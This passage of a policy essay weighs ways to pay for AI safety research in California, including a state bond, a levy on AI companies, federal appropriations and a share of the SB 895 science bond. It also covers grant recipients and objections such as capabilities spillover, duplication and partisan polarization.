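The sponsor then has to win the vote. Suppose a donor spends $25 million in all, about what Klein's campaign raised in 2004, to win a $1 billion bond. Voters have passed 35 percent of the initiatives that reached California's ballot. At those odds the expected gain is $350 million, or $14 for every dollar spent. Even with a 3 percent chance of winning, the donor could expect more research money from the campaign than from giving the $25 million directly to scientists. This calculation leaves out what taxpayers would pay.

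If California borrowed $1 billion at 4 percent and repaid it evenly over 20 years, the yearly payment would be

$1 billion × 0.04 / (1 − 1.04^(−20)) ≈ $74 million.

The total would be about $1.47 billion, or a little under $2 per Californian each year.

| Route | Public cost | Cost of winning it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| State bond of $1 billion | $74 million a year for 20 years | $8.2 million for signatures, plus a campaign | Slow to start |
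| Company levy raising $100 million a year | None directly, but companies would pay 1% of $10 billion in California revenue | The same signatures, plus a campaign against the companies | Rich opponents |
| Federal appropriation of $100 million a year | About 30 cents a year per American | Lobbying in Washington | Congress can end it every year |
| 2% of the SB 895 bond, or $150 million | $11 million a year for 20 years | Lobbying in Sacramento | Competes with every other science |

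A state bond would let California spend the money quickly once the bonds were sold, which matters if the most dangerous AI systems arrive within a decade. But California normally puts initiatives on the general-election ballot, so voters could not approve the bond before November 2028. If lawsuits then delayed the bonds for 35 months, as they did with Proposition 71, the first sale would be in October 2031. Californians would also be paying for research that protected people elsewhere.

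There is a good argument for funding safety research with a levy on AI companies, because they create the risk and profit from it. The public seems to agree that they should pay. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports significant support for economic policies that put AI companies "on the hook", even after people had read arguments against them. But proposals about taxes were less popular than those about jobs and training, and the survey did not focus on research. According to Verasight (2026), 69 percent of Americans would make AI companies give half of their stock to a public fund, but they might change their minds after a month of advertisements about companies leaving the state.

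A levy on AI companies is probably both the fairest way to pay for safety research and the hardest to win. One of the 2026 filings would have charged certain AI companies 1 to 2 percent of their California revenue, though the money would have gone to a regulator. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-033* (2026) warned that companies might respond by changing their research or investment plans in California. Companies that might have ignored a bond would also have a reason to fight a levy. Californians have already rejected a tobacco tax that would have paid for cancer research, as mentioned in the account of the Zurich initiative.

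A federal appropriation makes sense for AI safety research because the research would benefit the whole country. About two-thirds of both Democrats and Republicans would authorize CAISI, the federal AI testing office, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The Republican chairman of the House Science Committee thought CAISI's funding should "perhaps be higher" than its supporters had proposed (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*). But his committee does not control appropriations. Like the universities that lobbied for earmarks, AI safety advocates need an ally on the committees that do. They would also have to ask specifically for open grants, because CAISI would spend most of a larger budget on testing.

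AI safety research could receive a share of a wider science bond, a route that needs no signatures and could draw on the popularity of medicine. Seven in ten Americans would be more likely to support a candidate who wanted to spend more on medical research, according to Albany CEO's *National Survey Shows Americans Want Congress to Invest More in Science* (2026). Two percent of the money in SB 895 would be about four times the total funding of the British Alignment Project.

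Legislators have already written SB 895, so supporters of AI safety would have to persuade them to amend it before the March 2028 vote, or persuade the new foundation to fund the subject afterward. An earlier version of the bill gave priority to research that had lost federal grants, and AI safety never had many federal grants. Even so, this is probably the best state route for advocates without a rich sponsor, because they would lose little if the attempt failed.

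### Who would receive the grants

Universities and nonprofit research groups would be the natural applicants, but there may not be enough of them. If each project received the British Alignment Project's maximum grant of about $1.3 million, $100 million would pay for about 75 projects every year. The Alignment Project found its first 60 in eight countries, but a state fund would probably have to find nearly all of its projects in California.

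California is also the best place in the country to try. It has Stanford, Berkeley and most of the largest AI companies, and some company researchers might move to universities if grants were available. Researchers also need expensive computing, so the fund could spend more without having to find many more researchers. But much of the money spent on computing would go to the firms that rent out computers, some of which also develop AI.

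Starting small would be safer. An AI measure could limit each year's grants, as Proposition 71 limited each year's borrowing. The limit could start at perhaps $30 million and rise if reviewers found enough good applications.

Voters might resent giving public money to AI companies, since Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans have little or no trust in the companies' leaders. But company researchers know the most advanced models best. The fund could pay only outside teams and favor those that a company has already agreed to let study its models. It would then not need to force companies to cooperate, a power that would make it a regulator.

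Finding impartial reviewers would also be difficult, because many experts work for AI companies or for groups that would apply for funding. Like CIRM, an AI fund could look for reviewers outside California, for example in Britain and Canada.

### Objections to a public fund

A public fund for AI safety research might speed up the systems its supporters fear, because some safety research also makes AI more capable. For example, the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers came partly from alignment research, and it helped turn chatbots into popular products.

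The fund would add very little to spending on AI, perhaps $100 million a year compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars the industry is investing. But a published idea can be worth far more than the grant that paid for it, so a safety project could still help improve AI. Reviewers will sometimes misjudge this risk, but they should consider it for each project and prefer work that is more useful for controlling AI than for improving it, such as ways to detect when a model is deceiving its users.

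*Publicly funded research would duplicate what companies do.* A university team may spend two years on a question a company has already answered. This is a serious problem if the company keeps its results secret, because grant reviewers cannot tell which projects are redundant.

Some duplication of company research is useful. When a company reports that its model is safe, the public has good reason to want someone else to check. Public grants would add the most where companies have little reason to work, such as on methods that all developers could share or on failures that would embarrass the companies. The risk of duplication is a reason to choose projects carefully, and perhaps to keep the fund small, but the fund would still be useful.

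One objection is that a campaign would polarize the field. The AI Policy Institute describes the differences between the parties as negligible, but other polls suggest larger ones. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 77 percent of Democrats but only 53 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Republicans may have been reluctant to criticize a government their own party controlled. Support for the stock-transfer proposal fell by only five points when Verasight linked it to Senator Bernie Sanders, so opinions do not yet depend heavily on who proposes a policy.

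That can change, as it did for stem-cell research after the 2004 election. President Trump already dismisses fears of an AI takeover, and a ballot campaign run by California Democrats and funded by Anthropic could encourage other Republicans to side with him. The sponsors could reduce this risk by recruiting Republicans early and leaving regulation out of the measure. Even then, a few hostile appropriators in Washington could block more money than a California bond would raise.
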